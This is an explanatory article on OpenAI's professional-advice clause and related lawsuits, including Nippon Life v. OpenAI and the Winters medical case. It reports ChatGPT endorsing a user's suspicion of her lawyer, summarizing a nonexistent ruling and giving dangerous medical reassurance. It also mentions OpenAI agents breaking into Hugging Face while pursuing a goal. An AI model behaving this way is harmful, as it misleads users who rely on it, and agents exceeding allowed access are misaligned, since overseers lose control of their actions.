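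That GPT was called "Finance Counselor". Its builder described it as educational, and changed the name and description after another user suggested that it appeared to offer financial advice. Another builder had instructed a GPT for helping people with Asperger's communicate not to give medical advice. Other users guessed that it was flagged because its title sounded medical. They may have been wrong, because the builder of a demonstration GPT named "Sora Dough", after an invented pizza chain, also reported a flag. One user's alert disappeared after an update, so some of the flags may have been errors.

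OpenAI's checks also missed many GPTs that broke its rules. Rodriguez and colleagues searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and tested 782 of the GPTs they found. They had GPT-4o write five direct requests for each GPT, based on its description, and judge whether the responses complied with OpenAI's policies. GPT-4o's judgments matched a human's on 39 of the 40 exchanges used to check them.

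Overall, 58.7% of the GPTs gave at least one response that broke a rule. The share was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. The researchers didn't test the rule on medical and legal advice, and GPTs found through keyword searches aren't a representative sample, so the results don't show how often builders broke that rule.

In the comparison of custom GPTs with their underlying models, most of the violations came from behavior already present in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and customization tended to amplify them. Medical GPTs may well have had the same problem. If ChatGPT's default answer to a question about a rash was already tailored to the person asking, a builder could break the 2024 rule for shared GPTs by leaving that default unchanged.

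## What the clause does in disputes over liability

When someone blames OpenAI for bad advice, the company can argue that the customer broke the professional-advice clause. Courts have barely begun to consider that argument. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff instead uses the October 2025 update against the company.

### How a usage rule shifts responsibility

Suppose ChatGPT tells someone that a spreading rash is harmless, they skip the doctor, and the rash turns out to be Lyme disease. If they sue, OpenAI could answer that its rules barred them from using the service this way, so the harm was at least partly their own fault. It could also deny that it took them on as a patient. The clause supports that defense too, because it tells customers to involve a licensed professional, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI presented itself as one.

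The lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government in November 2025 read the clause similarly. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said OpenAI wanted to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give legal advice, which OpenAI's wording makes harder to show. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could even countersue the user for violating its terms. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's questions about its intent, so Leong's account of the motive is an informed guess.

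Roberts also doubted that the shift would work: "who knows if this is going to be sufficient." The doubt is reasonable, because a countersuit only makes sense if the user broke the rule. A person asking about their own rash did not break it on the narrow reading of the 2025 clause. The November 2026 wording rules out the argument that they did, because it covers only people who build or offer AI tools.

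A defense based on misuse has a similar weakness. In product liability law, misuse generally helps a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI can hardly claim that it could not foresee health questions, since it publishes figures on how many people ask them.

A professional relationship doesn't always need a formal agreement. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) cites a Minnesota case, *Togstad*, in which the court found that a relationship forms when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The lawyer had met the client once and never sent a bill. Under this test, a warning matters mainly because it makes reliance less reasonable. The warning in the Terms of Use does this more directly than the clause.

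The clause is more useful to OpenAI against a developer. If the answer about the rash came from a symptom-checking app with no doctor involved, the developer broke a rule that plainly applied to it. The patient could still sue OpenAI, but OpenAI could blame the developer.

### The case of the reopened settlement

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, the US subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The dispute began with Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. She worked for Nippon Express USA, which had bought a group policy from Nippon Life of America, though some coverage calls her a former employee of the insurer.

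In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) says it stopped paying her in November 2021 because it had decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up all her claims, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it responded that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion arguing, among other things, that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. In February 2025, the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so.

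By Nippon Life's count, she filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the closed case. She then added the insurer to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar requests. She also asked the court 14 times to accept disputed facts without proof. One filing cited a 2013 federal ruling that doesn't exist. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the ruling, ChatGPT summarized it.

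Nippon Life makes three claims:

- **Tortious interference with a contract:** OpenAI knowingly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process:** OpenAI helped her use court filings to retaliate against the insurer.
- **Unlicensed practice of law:** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted her papers without a license.

The plaintiff wants $300,000 in compensation, roughly what it says the filings cost it, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

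Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Illinois has a 1917 statute banning corporations from providing legal services. Nippon Life instead relied on an older law, originally written for unlicensed individuals, which leaves more room to argue about whether a chatbot can practice law at all.

### What Nippon Life makes of the October update

Nippon Life describes the October 2025 update inconsistently. One passage correctly says that OpenAI restricted what users could do, and adds that the earlier terms "did not prohibit users" from using ChatGPT to draft legal papers or give legal advice. Another says OpenAI waited until 29 October to "prohibit ChatGPT from providing legal assistance", and treats the delay as evidence of complicity.

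The second passage repeats the mistake in the viral posts. The update restricted users, and the Model Spec still allowed ChatGPT to explain the law.

The first passage is roughly right about January 2025, when Dela Torre started using ChatGPT for her case, because no such clause applied to ordinary users then. But it omits the 2023 rule, which applied to everyone. That history might have helped Nippon Life more than the claim that there had been no restriction, because it suggests that OpenAI recognized the risk and then relaxed the rule.

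Even so, the clause would probably not have stopped Dela Torre, because she was using ChatGPT for her own case, which the narrow reading allows. Nippon Life may also have trouble using the update at trial. To avoid discouraging companies from fixing problems, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars evidence of later precautions when a party offers it to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defective design.

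In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specializes in AI, treats the update as an admission, but dates it to October 2024 instead of October 2025. The error matters because Kahana argues that OpenAI knew of the risk and addressed it inadequately, and that harm then followed. The update actually came after every filing that Nippon Life dates, the last of which is from July 2025. Kahana also writes that the insurer blames marketing about the bar exam for Dela Torre's trust in ChatGPT. In the complaint, the insurer mentions the exam only to say that ChatGPT passed it but has no license.

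Kahana's main argument, which doesn't depend on the date, is that the case is about a defective product. On this view, OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to refuse tailored legal conclusions, and a manufacturer can't escape responsibility for an unreasonably dangerous design by printing a disclaimer. If a court accepted this, the professional-advice clause would give OpenAI little protection. But such refusals would also hurt people who get correct answers and have nowhere else to ask, and a court would have to weigh that harm before calling the alternative design reasonable.

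### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI first said that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the quality of her arguments was for the judge in her own cases to assess.

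OpenAI also told the court that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. That warning was already in the Terms of Use when Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter. It has limited force against Nippon Life, which never agreed to those terms or relied on ChatGPT. At most, it supports OpenAI's claim that it did not intend for her to treat the chatbot as her lawyer.

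Intent is central to the interference claim. As Kalish recounts, OpenAI argued that software that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to induce anyone to break a contract. Nippon Life replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had trained the model and monitored the chats. Nippon Life also cited OpenAI's account of a security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "going to extreme lengths" to reach a goal, but it holds that persistence doesn't show that an AI desired an outcome.

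OpenAI praises ChatGPT's help with legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. These positions are more compatible than Kalish thinks, because a law library also helps people without lawyers despite having no legal skill or intentions. But a library doesn't read a letter from a visitor's lawyer and tell the visitor that the lawyer is manipulating them.

The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion.

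### When an answer counts as practicing law or medicine

OpenAI's contract with its users can't settle whether ChatGPT is practicing law. If an answer counts as unlicensed practice, telling the user to involve a lawyer doesn't make it lawful. The Illinois law also forbids, among other things, presenting a chatbot as a lawyer, and the clause may help OpenAI show that it never did this with ChatGPT.

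States define legal practice differently, and older disputes give only rough guidance. Bloomberg Government describes a non-lawyer who was convicted in 1967 over a best-selling book on estate planning, a conviction later overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014, South Carolina's supreme court found that the website LegalZoom was not practicing law when it helped customers fill in forms with their own information. If Nippon Life's account is right, ChatGPT went further with Dela Torre by assessing her lawyer's advice and supplying arguments for her particular case. Kalish thinks a friend who had done the same would clearly have broken the law.

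Medicine raises the same problem. California makes it a crime to diagnose or treat people without a license, but lawmakers wrote that rule for human practitioners. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a diagnosis and, if so, whether OpenAI made it.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, raised that question when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he gave ChatGPT his medical records, X-rays and laboratory results. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and advised him to rest in a recliner. On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

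His lawyers say that ChatGPT was more careful at first. In October 2024 it told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. By February 2025 it was interpreting his prostate test and offering to help with a treatment plan. The lawyers also say its disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. The study that measured the decline in disclaimers used separate questions, so its results can't show whether long conversations have this effect.

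According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. OpenAI can't rely on the October 2025 clause, which took effect three months after the man's emergency, and the clause's current version wouldn't apply to someone asking about himself.

### California's rules on disclosure and credentials

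Two California laws deal with medical AI more directly. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. They don't need to include this notice if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. The law doesn't cover someone at home who asks ChatGPT about a rash.

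AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using words in their advertising or products that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Licensing boards can enforce the ban. An app that called its chatbot "Dr. Patel, MD" would violate AB 489, but an app that gave the same diagnosis and described itself as software would not.

OpenAI's November 2026 ban on implying that an AI has professional credentials resembles AB 489, but the ban also covers law and other professions. OpenAI has not said that AB 489 prompted the change, and the company had other reasons to make it because it faced lawsuits over medical and legal advice.

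### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes the main charge in the October suits as making unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states' examples include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and failing to discourage suicide. The article's account of the allegations does not include the professional-advice clause, although a complaint could still quote it as background. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

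The states' case is about what OpenAI told the public, so they don't need the clause. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged users to trust ChatGPT to help manage their healthcare, without disclosing that it could be wrong. OpenAI could reply that its terms contained a warning. But fine print doesn't usually excuse a misleading advertisement, and the warning could also help a state show that OpenAI knew about the risk.

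### Fair notice or fine print

OpenAI's rules can reasonably be treated as fair notice. The Terms of Use include a plain warning, and the Usage Policies specify when businesses need a professional. Leong told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that "the machine is not your mother", let alone their lawyer or doctor. Courts expect something similar of people who represent themselves. Pierga quotes the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, which wrote in January 2026 that these litigants must "shoulder responsibility" for accurate filings even when they use AI.

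The objection is that OpenAI invites the reliance it warns against. It told the Illinois court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice", which is true only if people without lawyers use it for legal problems. Pierga reports that people without lawyers filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, and Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented filings. Many of these litigants can't afford a lawyer, so telling them to involve one doesn't give them an alternative to ChatGPT.

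Roberts worried that the clause would "hurt pro se litigants" (people who represent themselves) because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway. But the clause probably didn't cover people working on their own cases in 2025 and doesn't now. The warning in the Terms of Use is a greater risk to them because it applies to every user.

The clause gives reasonable notice to companies building medical or legal apps, which can be expected to read the rules before launch. It is poor notice for patients and litigants because they are more likely to have seen OpenAI's advertisements than its policy page, and because the rule there mostly concerns others, such as app developers.
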